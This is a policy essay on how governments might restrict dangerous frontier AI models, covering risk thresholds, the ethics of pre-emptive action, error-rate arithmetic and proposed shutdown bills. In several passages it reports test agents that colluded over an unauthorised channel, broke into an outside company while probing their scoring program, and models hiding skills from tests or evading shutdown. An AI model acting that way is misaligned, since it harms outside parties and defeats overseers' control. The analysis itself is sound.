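The clearest example so far of a capability threshold in use is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical cyber level, the highest in its own safety framework. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited access to the model's full abilities to a small group of testers.

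OpenAI could not have made this distinction with a compute threshold. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would presumably have put Astra in the same class as GPT-4 and dozens of other models. OpenAI singled Astra out by testing it before release, and learned from the tests which of the model's abilities to restrict.

The company also tightened its controls 25 days before it reached a conclusion. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard than proof, and the weakness of negative results is a good reason to use it. Proof would have been hard to obtain here, because Astra failed many of the challenges in Irregular's tests, and someone who wanted to release the model could have pointed to those failures. But as models improve, developers will be able to rule out less and less, and a regulator who applied this standard strictly might designate every new frontier model.

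The case is weaker evidence that thresholds would work as law. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran or commissioned the tests, interpreted them and decided what would follow. It also started selling the model two days after giving it the highest danger rating. This is defensible if the safeguards hold, since a hosted model that refuses to write attacks is less dangerous than the same model without restrictions. But the public's safety then depended on the refusals, which users have often found ways around. An outside authority using the same threshold might have set a different condition for release or taken much longer to decide.

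### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, a month before the Astra announcement, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

METR published the findings of its investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked and seemed less focused on stealing the answers.

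The agents evidently had information that they were being scored, and the test led to the break-in. A licence needed only for release would not have applied yet, nor would the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409. A threshold for single models would also have missed part of the danger, because the attack depended on hundreds of agents working together, much as in the case Ball and Ramakrishnan had imagined.

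Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to the public. They want auditors to examine a company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Such an auditor could have asked OpenAI before July how it kept the agents apart and who would notice if they left the test network. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents, which suggests that it had no good answer to the second question.

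A release check therefore comes too late for this kind of harm, though it remains useful against misuse by customers. Testing capabilities earlier solves only part of the problem, because evaluators have to run a possibly dangerous model to find out whether it is dangerous, and they must decide how strongly to contain it before they know the result. Compute is useful here because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins. A law could require strong isolation, during tests and ordinary internal use, for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Test results could then determine whether to relax those precautions and on what terms to release the model.

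A threshold based on model size would miss a small distilled model with strong hacking skills. A careful developer could isolate every model it tests for hacking, whatever its size, because the burden would be small compared with the harm from a break-in.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Both sides argue from examples because nobody has published error rates for any of these thresholds. Calculating error rates requires an agreed definition of a dangerous model, such as one that can take over a defended company network in at least one attempt in ten. Evaluators would then have to give the same test to models above and below the threshold.

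False alarms are the easier error to measure. Kumar and Manning expected 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Suppose careful testing found that eight of them met the definition. The other 69, or about 90 percent, would be false alarms. That rate might be acceptable for a rule that only requires notification, but much less so for one that requires a licence.

Measuring how many dangerous models a threshold misses requires testing models the rules don't cover, which an understaffed regulator has little reason to do. It would also take a large sample. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, roughly 290 of them below the European threshold. If evaluators tested 50 of those at random and found none dangerous, the rest could still include around 15 dangerous ones, by the same 95 percent standard as before. Evaluators would do better to concentrate on the likeliest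 candidates, such as models distilled from frontier systems and small models with high coding scores. Finding several dangerous ones would seriously weaken the case for compute as a first filter. If a thorough search found none, Heim's critics would have to explain why the loopholes they describe matter so little in practice.

For capability thresholds, the most useful figure would be the share of negative results that later prove wrong. Evaluators could retest models six months after clearing them, using the best tools and prompts users have developed since. Developers could also report every case in which a model did something, in use or in a later test, that an earlier evaluation had found it unable to do.

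Records of actual harm would also help, but they are scarce. Polls from June and September 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Fable 5. That counts a little against the most alarming predictions. But poll respondents may never hear about an intrusion at a power company, and they can't say which model an attacker used. Investigators would have to record the model used in each serious incident, along with its training compute and earlier test scores.

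The European AI Office could begin this work now, since it can demand documents and evaluate models itself. Outsiders can't calculate either error rate for the American class of covered frontier models, because the NSA's test and its threshold are classified.

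## Which justifications for pre-emptive action carry over to AI?

A regulator who doesn't know how often a test is wrong may still have to decide whether to hold back a model that the test has flagged. Generals and police officers have faced similar decisions for much longer, and lawyers and philosophers, thinking of ships, armies and terrorist suspects, have worked out conditions for acting against someone who has not yet done any harm. Some of these conditions fit a language model well, but others make sense only if there is an enemy.

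### Striking first in war

In December 1837, Canadian militiamen under a Royal Navy commander crossed into New York State and seized the Caroline, an American steamer leased by rebels against British rule in Canada. They set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain called the raid self-defence. On 24 April 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force used also had to stay within the limits of that need. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this standard in 1842 but maintained that the raid had met it.

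In a less often quoted part of his note, Webster required Britain to show that warning the people on board would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight or separated the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing and holding the ship would not have been enough. These requirements are more useful for AI than the famous phrase, because most of them describe a milder step that an official could try first.

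Taken literally, Webster's phrase rules out nearly all pre-emptive action. Even the Caroline raid may not have qualified. *The Merits of the Case*, Craig Forcese's chapter on the dispute, quotes a historian who thought the raid "hardly met" the requirements. Michael Doyle, a political scientist and former UN official, described his search for other examples in a Carnegie Council talk, *Striking First* (2008). He found only one that came close, when the Netherlands acted on 8 December 1941 against an expected Japanese attack.

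Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), replaced imminent attack with "sufficient threat" as the test for striking first. He meant an obvious intention to injure, enough active preparation to make that intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. His main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and massed troops in the Sinai, and President Nasser had announced that the aim of any war would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thought it unlikely that Egypt meant to attack first. But Egypt could leave its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Walzer still rejected preventive war, because it means killing soldiers who "may or may not represent a distant danger".

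Doyle would allow preventive action in rare cases and proposed four standards for judging it. Lethality is the loss of life the threat would cause, and likelihood is the chance it will happen. Legitimacy covers proportionality, necessity and careful deliberation. Legality covers whether the threatening party has broken the law and how far the response would break it. Doyle thought Webster's standard too strict and President George W. Bush's doctrine much too loose, because Bush had claimed a right to act against threats as he perceived them, and every other state could claim the same right.

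### Emergency measures at home

*The Morality of Security* (Floyd, 2019) examines when it is right to treat an issue as a security emergency. It adapts the conditions for a just war, because wars and security emergencies both involve measures that people would ordinarily reject, such as systematic infringements of civil liberties.

Floyd summarised her conditions in a journal symposium on the book, *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022). Something must face a real threat to its survival or essential character, and it must deserve protection, which depends on whether it serves basic human needs. The people acting must sincerely intend to protect it. They must expect to do more good than harm, and to be more likely to succeed than with milder measures. Once emergency measures begin, they must deal only with that threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain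 human rights. They must stop when the threat has gone, or immediately if the measures were unjust from the start.

She leaves out two familiar conditions, last resort and legitimate authority. In her view, last resort marks the point at which emergency measures become a duty, so officials are permitted to use them before then. She leaves out legitimate authority because groups other than states can also declare an emergency.

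Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner's *Preventive Justice* (2014) is about coercing individuals before they commit an offence, for instance by detaining those whom officials consider dangerous. The University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project* quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought preventive justice preferable in every respect to punishing people afterwards. Ashworth and Zedner disagree, because a state has a duty both to protect people and to treat them as responsible adults, and early intervention may mean coercing someone before there is even reasonable suspicion. According to UKRI's project description, *Preventive Justice*, the research aimed to find principles to limit prevention.

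Politicians often defend harsh measures by asking what people would permit if a bomb were ticking. Zedner, in *Terrorism, the ticking bomb, and criminal justice values* (2008), argues that an official who relies on this scenario should have to show that the facts match it. The threat must be real, imminent and grave enough to justify the proposed measure, and there must be firm evidence that the people affected pose it. Milder measures must be inadequate, and the proposed one must be likely to work. If any of these conditions is not met, the measure is unjustified.

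### Imminence and the last chance to act

Doyle's example of a true emergency is a hijacked aircraft carrying a radioactive bomb towards an American city. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model does not create such an immediate threat, because somebody still has to download the model, choose a target and carry out an attack, perhaps months later.

Yet the day before publication may be the last day anyone can prevent those attacks. Walzer's point about waiting and Doyle's rule that nobody should act before the last clear chance both apply here. On this reading, the loss of control must be imminent, but the harm can come later.

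A hosted model doesn't normally meet even this weaker condition, because its developer can withdraw it tomorrow as easily as today. It may meet the condition if a thief is about to copy the weights or a user is about to save a working attack. An official who relies on either exception needs evidence about that thief or user, and a high score on a hacking test does not provide it.

Zedner would probably object to the change. She wants the harm to be imminent, and suggests that policymakers should have to say how many hours, days or weeks away it is. If losing control were enough to justify action, an official could claim a last chance before the release of almost any powerful software, because nobody can recall software once it is released. Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* describes a Cold War parallel, in which similar reasoning could have justified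 attacking the Soviet Union and China at the last chance before they acquired nuclear weapons. Few people now regret that American presidents didn't attack.

A last chance to act is a reason to decide now, but whether to act still depends on how likely and how bad the harm is. Stopping one developer may delay the loss of control by only a few months, until another developer publishes an equally good model.

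### Threats without an aggressor

Self-defence is easiest to justify against someone who has chosen to attack, which a developer about to release a model has not done. The developer is more like the soldiers in Walzer's argument against preventive war, who are going about legitimate activities when another country decides that they may become dangerous. According to Christopher Preble's review of *Striking First*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in a reply printed with Doyle's lectures, suggested adding a fifth standard to Doyle's four, under which force may fall only on those directly implicated in the wrong. Someone whose product a criminal might misuse is seldom implicated in that sense.

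In philosophy, an innocent threat is a person who endangers someone else without choosing to. In Robert Nozick's example, somebody throws a man down a well, and he will crush the person at the bottom. Philosophers disagree about whether that person may kill the falling man in self-defence, but hardly anyone would object to catching him in a net. Suspending a product is closer to catching the man than to killing him.

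Quarantine is a better precedent than self-defence. Officials may confine a traveller with a contagious disease for a time even though he has done nothing wrong. Floyd's theory covers threats that nobody intends, and E-International Relations' *Interview* with her gives the response to Covid-19 as evidence that governments take emergency action against them. But many ethicists think that a society owes something, such as food or lost wages, to people it confines for everyone else's benefit. By the same reasoning, a government that suspends a blameless developer's model may owe the company an explanation, and perhaps compensation, which it would not owe an aggressor.

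Hostile intent still matters when officials know of a particular attacker. If a foreign intelligence service is using a model to plan break-ins, its intent is a good reason to close its accounts, but a much weaker reason to close everyone else's.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are an odd case, because METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. But nobody has to settle whether software can intend harm before stopping it.

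### How sure an official must be

Dipert (2021) argues that the morality of both pre-emptive and preventive war depends on how well justified the belief in the threat is. For AI models, much of that justification comes from a test, and even an accurate test can mislead when what it looks for is rare.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe if its developer released it. A test catches 90 percent of these models but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. That makes 5,085 flagged models, of which 90 are dangerous:

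90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percent

Let C be the cost of restricting one model and H the harm from one catastrophe, in the same units. Restricting a flagged model is worthwhile on average only if 0.018 × H is greater than C, so H must be more than about 56 times C. If a restriction cost $100 million, the catastrophe would have to do more than about $5.6 billion of damage. That threshold is high but not absurd, since a widely quoted estimate puts the damage from the 2017 NotPetya malware at about $10 billion.

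The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, so the table varies only that and keeps the test the same. The last column covers the case where officials restrict only models flagged by two tests whose errors are unrelated. It leaves out any harm from waiting for the second result.

| Dangerous models (invented) | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | H must exceed, after one test | H must exceed, after two tests |
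|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 percent | 6.5 × C | 1.3 × C |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 percent | 56 × C | 4.1 × C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18 percent | 556 × C | 32 × C |

In practice there are only dozens of large models. Kumar and Manning expected 77 above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. If 1 in 1,000 models is dangerous, the test would flag about four harmless models in a group that size, and there would be only about a 7 percent chance that the group contained a dangerous one. Officials would probably see several false alarms before a true one, and might stop trusting the test.

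For people, Zedner would set the standard of proof according to the type of legal procedure, from a balance of probabilities up to proof beyond reasonable doubt. None of the flagged models in the middle row would meet even the lower standard, since a chance of 1.8 percent is far below it. Zedner (2010), in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, also warned that punishing people in advance relies on very questionable assumptions about how well anyone can predict.

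A high standard of proof protects people from punishment for things they haven't done. A model has no presumption of innocence, and the company behind it would lose income, but nobody would go to prison. It seems reasonable to act on much less than an even chance of harm if the harm would be enormous and the measure is mild. Aviation authorities ground aircraft after a suspicious crash without first establishing that another one is likely. But officials who use this lower standard should not also call the developer an enemy, because that accusation needs stronger proof.

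### What a short hold changes

Now suppose that a two-week hold before release costs one fiftieth as much as a lasting restriction, and that evaluators use the time to run the second test. The hold applies to all 5,085 flagged models. The second test again flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless ones. Only the models that fail both tests face a lasting restriction, and about 24 percent of them are dangerous.

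Officials now spend about 5 × C, including the holds, for each catastrophe they prevent, compared with about 56 × C if they restrict every model the first test flags. Nearly all of the saving comes from lifting the hold on harmless models after two weeks.

The second test also clears nine dangerous models that the first one flagged. Officials could stop those nine by ignoring the second test, which would add about 517 × C of harm for each one stopped. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as a restriction should therefore keep every model flagged by the first test off the market, whatever the result of the second.

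The assumption that errors are unrelated is optimistic. If a model detects that it is being tested and hides a skill, it will probably do so again two weeks later. Most of the 4,995 harmless models might also fail again if evaluators repeated the first test. Evaluators would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a search by outside hackers or an inspection of the training data.

A two-week hold without a second test only delays a catastrophe unless somebody uses the time to make the world safer, for instance by repairing the software that the model can attack.

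Holds also help with an objection that Ian Loader, a criminologist, raised in Floyd and colleagues' symposium. Floyd's conditions require officials to gather evidence and compare possible futures, which takes time, but people declare emergencies because they think there is no time. An official with weak evidence could impose a hold and use the time to find out whether a stronger measure is justified.

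### When nobody knows the odds

The calculation needs a figure for how many models are dangerous, and nobody has one. Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that in some such cases people should stop averaging over possible outcomes and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He took three conditions for doing so from the philosopher John Rawls: the decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care fairly little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, since otherwise a vivid story could justify any precaution.

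For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the probabilities are plausibly unknown and the outcome unacceptable. Whether people care little about the gains they give up depends on how long the measure lasts. They probably care little about waiting two weeks for a new model, but giving it up permanently might deprive them of medical discoveries they care about greatly. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a short hold more easily than a ban. It fits most cyberattacks less well, because governments and insurers already tolerate them.

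The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions create risks too. Suppose a model could help an attacker exploit a flaw in the grid and black out a city, but could also help the power company find the flaw first. Releasing the model and restricting it then have the same worst outcome, so Gardiner's rule gives no reason to prefer either. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided officials count the costs and dangers of the precaution. For irreversible harms, he compares delay to buying an option, which means paying now to keep a choice open until people know more.

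Both would reject the calculation if an official used a guess of 1 in 1,000 to clear a flagged model whose worst outcome was unacceptable. Someone who prefers the calculation can answer that every restriction implies a view of how large H is relative to C, and that officials should state theirs so that others can dispute it. The two approaches often lead to the same decision about a two-week hold. They are more likely to differ on the models that fail the first test and pass the second, including the nine that are still dangerous.

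### Milder measures and lower burdens

Webster's list of alternatives to the raid applies to AI almost unchanged. Officials can warn the developer, wait for a repair, shut out suspicious users or disable one function before suspending a whole model. Most of these steps are possible only while the model is hosted.

Paul Roe, another contributor to the symposium, pointed out that much security work manages a danger rather than eliminating it. In his example, police can respond to a wave of burglaries by arresting the burglars, but homeowners can also fit alarms and build fences, and a town can open youth centres that teach job skills. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals for stronger defences are the AI equivalent of the alarms. Floyd would permit emergency measures only if they were more likely to succeed than options like these. That is hard to show when an attacker can switch to another model.

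Preble similarly criticizes Doyle and his respondents for mostly taking for granted that a preventive war will achieve its aim without excessive harm or expense. The war in Iraq showed how risky that assumption is. Restrictions on AI are less likely to go disastrously wrong, but their proponents can make the same mistake if they count every attack a model might have assisted as an attack prevented.

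Restricting a model also does far less damage than a war, which should make it easier to justify. Doyle regarded the American naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as justified prevention, but thought an invasion of Cuba would not have been. Floyd wrote in her reply to critics that greater harm requires a higher threshold of justification. Suspending a model for two weeks might therefore be reasonable on evidence that would not justify bombing a data centre.

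This argument is dangerous because officials use a measure more often when it is mild. Zedner notes that governments introduce emergency powers against the gravest threats and soon apply them to lesser ones. Loader also says that security officials find new targets for powers they received to fight terrorism. If each suspension only has to be mild, officials could impose fifty without anyone assessing their combined burden.

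Floyd also has a useful rule for judging whether a measure is proportionate. The only benefit that counts is protection from the threat that officials have named. A government that restricts a model because of hacking can't also count disciplining an uncooperative company or gaining an advantage over China.

### Who may act, and when they must stop

Walzer allowed states to strike earlier than individuals may because states have no police to call on. That reasoning doesn't apply to a government dealing with a company in its own territory, because the government has inspectors, courts and a legislature, and can usually give the company an order without emergency powers. It can claim the looser standard only for the part of the problem outside its control, such as a foreign intelligence service.

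Doyle wanted a president planning preventive action to go to Congress and then to the UN Security Council. If a permanent member wrongly vetoed the action, the president should return to Congress for a declaration of war, and national and international commissions should examine the decision afterwards. Preble thought Doyle's book neglected Congress, although Doyle called its involvement "absolutely essential" in his talk. For AI, the equivalent is a power that the legislature has granted, with some form of independent review.

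Floyd's view that other groups may also act partly carries over to AI. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public without waiting for an official order, and nobody questioned its authority over its own product. But a company has no authority to restrict a rival's model.

Floyd's conditions for ending pre-emptive action carry over well to AI. Officials should end a restriction when the developer has repaired the fault or the likely victims have fixed their software. They should also end it when an equally capable model becomes available without restrictions, because by then it no longer protects anyone. Floyd would also have them announce the end publicly and repair some of the damage. Some risks never quite disappear, so officials would need to decide in advance how much danger they will tolerate.

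### The June 2026 order

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. The threat may well have been real, given the reported bypass of the safeguards and AISI's test results. But the public record cannot show how much the bypass allowed people to do, or whether anyone hostile had used it.

The last-chance argument does little to help the government, because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled and there was no plan to publish the weights. The case for acting that day has to rest on harm already under way, so it depends entirely on the secret evidence. If a foreign service was using the models to break into American networks, the government might have met even Webster's standard. A few days' delay would have done much less harm if the department had only a report from a rival company's researchers.

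The letter is weakest on necessity. The first item on Webster's list was a warning, and Anthropic reportedly had no chance to fix the flaw first. Officials may have raised it privately, or may have known that a repair would take weeks, but outsiders can't check. Zedner also rules out measures based on general suspicion or membership of a suspect group, and the letter applied to every foreign person in the world. Any of them could be a spy, which is presumably why the department included them all. But a spy could also use an American citizen's account, and the letter didn't restrict Americans, who kept their access until Anthropic shut everyone out.

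It is also unclear how much protection the suspension gave. A determined attacker could have switched to another company's model, while defenders lost two strong ones. Without knowing what the bypass exposed, nobody outside government can say whether the suspension hindered attackers more than defenders.

Floyd's condition of sincere intention is hard to apply to the June letter because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's March designation was retaliation. No public evidence shows the same motive behind the letter, which came from a different department. That department's legal authority was also doubtful because it relied on a reading of export law it had never used before.

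The department's action does best on the criterion of stopping. The department relaxed the controls after two weeks and withdrew them four days later, which is about as long as the hypothetical hold in the example. We would need the same unpublished evidence to know whether it did so because the danger had passed or because the danger had been smaller than officials feared. Based on the public evidence, a hold of a few days while engineers examined the bypass would have been easy to defend, but a worldwide licence requirement was not.

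### The conditions compared

| Condition | Does it carry over? | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | In changed form | The loss of control must be close, as it is just before a developer publishes weights; a hosted model needs evidence of harm under way |
| Hostile intent | Fails against developers | It can justify shutting out a known attacker; action against a blameless developer has to rest on reasoning like that for quarantine |
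| Evidence | In changed form | Less than an even chance can be enough for a short hold, if the possible harm is very large |
| Necessity | Yes | Officials must first consider warnings, repairs and limits on particular users or functions |
| Chance of success | Yes | A restriction must still help when attackers can switch to other models |
| Proportionality | Yes, with a lower bar than for war | The costs include lost defensive work and the combined effect of repeated restrictions |
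| Sincere intention | Yes | Officials may count only protection from the threat they have named |
| Rightful authority | Yes, more strictly than in war | A government dealing with a company at home needs a power that the legislature has granted |
| Termination | Yes | The restriction ends after a repair, or once an equally capable model is freely available |

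## Can emergency powers over AI be kept within limits?

A rule that officials must try a warning first, or stop once the danger has passed, does little good unless someone else can check whether they have obeyed it. The June letter gave Anthropic few ways to get such a check. Several later proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model while giving the developer more protection. Two are bills in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and the Center for American Progress has outlined such a power without writing a bill.

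The proposals draw on seven safeguards. A published standard lets a developer know in advance what would count as too dangerous. A stated reason commits officials to a version of the facts, and a hearing lets the developer point out mistakes in it. In an independent technical review, someone outside both the agency and the company examines the model. A court can cancel an unlawful order. A time limit ends the order unless officials extend it, and a route to removal lets the developer end it sooner, for instance by repairing the fault.

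| Design | Published standard | Stated reason | Hearing | Independent technical review | Court | Time limit | Route to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute figure and listed criteria | Yes | Written arguments | Expert panel may send an alert | EU courts | None | Reassessment after six months |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; the test is classified | "As appropriate" | None | None | No enforceable right | 30 days of government access | None |
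| June 2026 letter | None | Legal provisions, few facts | None known | None known | Narrow review | None known | Up to the department |
| FRONTIER Act | Definition in the bill | In writing | On request, after the order | Licensed evaluators, but Commerce can act without them | Only after a final order | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Required once stated criteria are met |
| AI Kill Switch Act | List of incidents | Report to Congress | Petition, with an answer due in five days | None required | From the first day | None | The same petition |
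| Anthropic's draft | Size of harm and three causes | Detailed determination | Before a judge | Evaluators that developers may pay | A judge must give the order | Presumably up to the court | Presumably up to the court |
| Center for American Progress | "Clear processes" | Mandatory disclosure | No details | No details | Yes | "Temporary" | Possible override by Congress |

### The two House bills

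Members of Congress introduced both bills on 23 July 2026, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, also had the June letter in mind. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), he called it awkward that the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law against Anthropic's models.

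The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be close, but the harm may be far off, so the power is broader than the word "imminent" suggests.

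The Secretary has to start with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the department must hand over all the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.

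A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order must state what would end it.

On paper this is the most careful of the proposals, but it has a large gap, because no court may review a provisional order until a final order follows. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without court review. An official who wanted to hurt a company could let a provisional order run for 45 days and then drop it, although the bill forbids a second one on the same facts. Courts could still hear a claim that the section, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. That exception probably wouldn't cover the argument on which Anthropic won its case before Judge Lin, that officials had retaliated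 against it for public criticism.

The bill also requires little technical evidence. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published relevant methods, so if it has published none, no assessment is required. The largest developers would have to retain licensed evaluators, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. However, the Secretary may act without a referral and may choose the officer who conducts the hearing.

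The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, during which the order stays in force, and the petition fails if the Secretary doesn't respond within five days. The company can go to the D.C. Circuit immediately, which is an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, but the order has no end date.

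This bill's list of incidents does not include a reported bypass of safeguards, like the one in June, so the bill would not have authorised the suspension of Fable 5. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion still applied once the agents had left the test.

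Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Both bills expire when the new Congress meets in January unless the present one passes them. Democrats will then have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that Trump opposed would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might get that many votes, but thinks stricter rules would not.

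### Anthropic's draft

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives its main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The draft would not cover a model that ruined thousands of people through bad financial advice, however large the losses.

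Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. The power could still be used, because the test concerns what might happen next. A small break-in could be good evidence that the same model might soon cause a large one, but the government would have to persuade a judge of that.

Under the draft bill, Commerce officials would need an order from a judge of the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other agency could halt a model on its own. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer periodically and report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

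The draft bill uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, $1 billion and 50 people. The two bills differ mainly in who decides and how much must be proved. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the draft and objected that Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not have to defer to the department's view. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model running. thezvi reprints his comments and those of several other critics in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

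### When the regulated company writes the bill

The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* pointed out that the law would regulate the company that drafted it. thezvi went further and concluded that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had proposed regulating developers instead of models, called the draft "astonishingly bad".

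Some of the terms do suit Anthropic. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would not need a government licence. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome review. The draft would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, objected by quoting Anthropic's June framework, under which federal law should override state law only if it is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores considers the draft weaker than that.

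But Anthropic also has an unusual reason to distrust officials, who blacklisted it in March 2026 and suspended its best models that June. Bullock, who considers the draft "pretty reasonable" though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, conceded that an emergency shutdown power would be among the easiest powers for a president to abuse against a disliked company. Self-interest and experience both give Anthropic reason to favour a weak shutdown power, so its motives don't show whether the draft is right.

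Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency while guarding a substantial power against abuse. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and pointed out that a court could halt a laboratory's internal use of a model as well as its release. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi welcomed that change but insisted that officials must be able to take a model down before arguing the case, subject to a quick challenge in court.

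Anthropic (2026) had already described something similar in its June framework, which listed several ways to restrain an agency, including a temporary measure that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic also suggested that an agency should treat equally capable models alike, which would have made it harder to single out Fable 5 while competitors' models stayed on sale.

### The older powers

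Cimino added that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That seems to conflict with reports that no other department could suspend a model. If he is right, an official who expected to lose before the judge could send another letter like the one in June. Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the ordinary rules on challenging agencies in court, so the company would have fewer legal arguments than under the new law.

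The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still cite other grounds, such as the risk in Lutnick's letter that foreign military intelligence would get the models.

The Center for American Progress has the better answer to that problem. It would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, but would require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override "regardless of the authority used". It wants these safeguards to apply so widely because of the ways an administration could abuse its power. In its examples, an administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, or hold back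 one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own.

The congressional override would be a limited check because the president could veto it. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has had to pass a law to cancel an executive action. Trump twice used his veto in 2019, after both houses had voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. A restriction that lapses unless Congress or a judge approves it would avoid this problem, because the president could not keep it in force with a veto.

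### MetLife and the missing explanation

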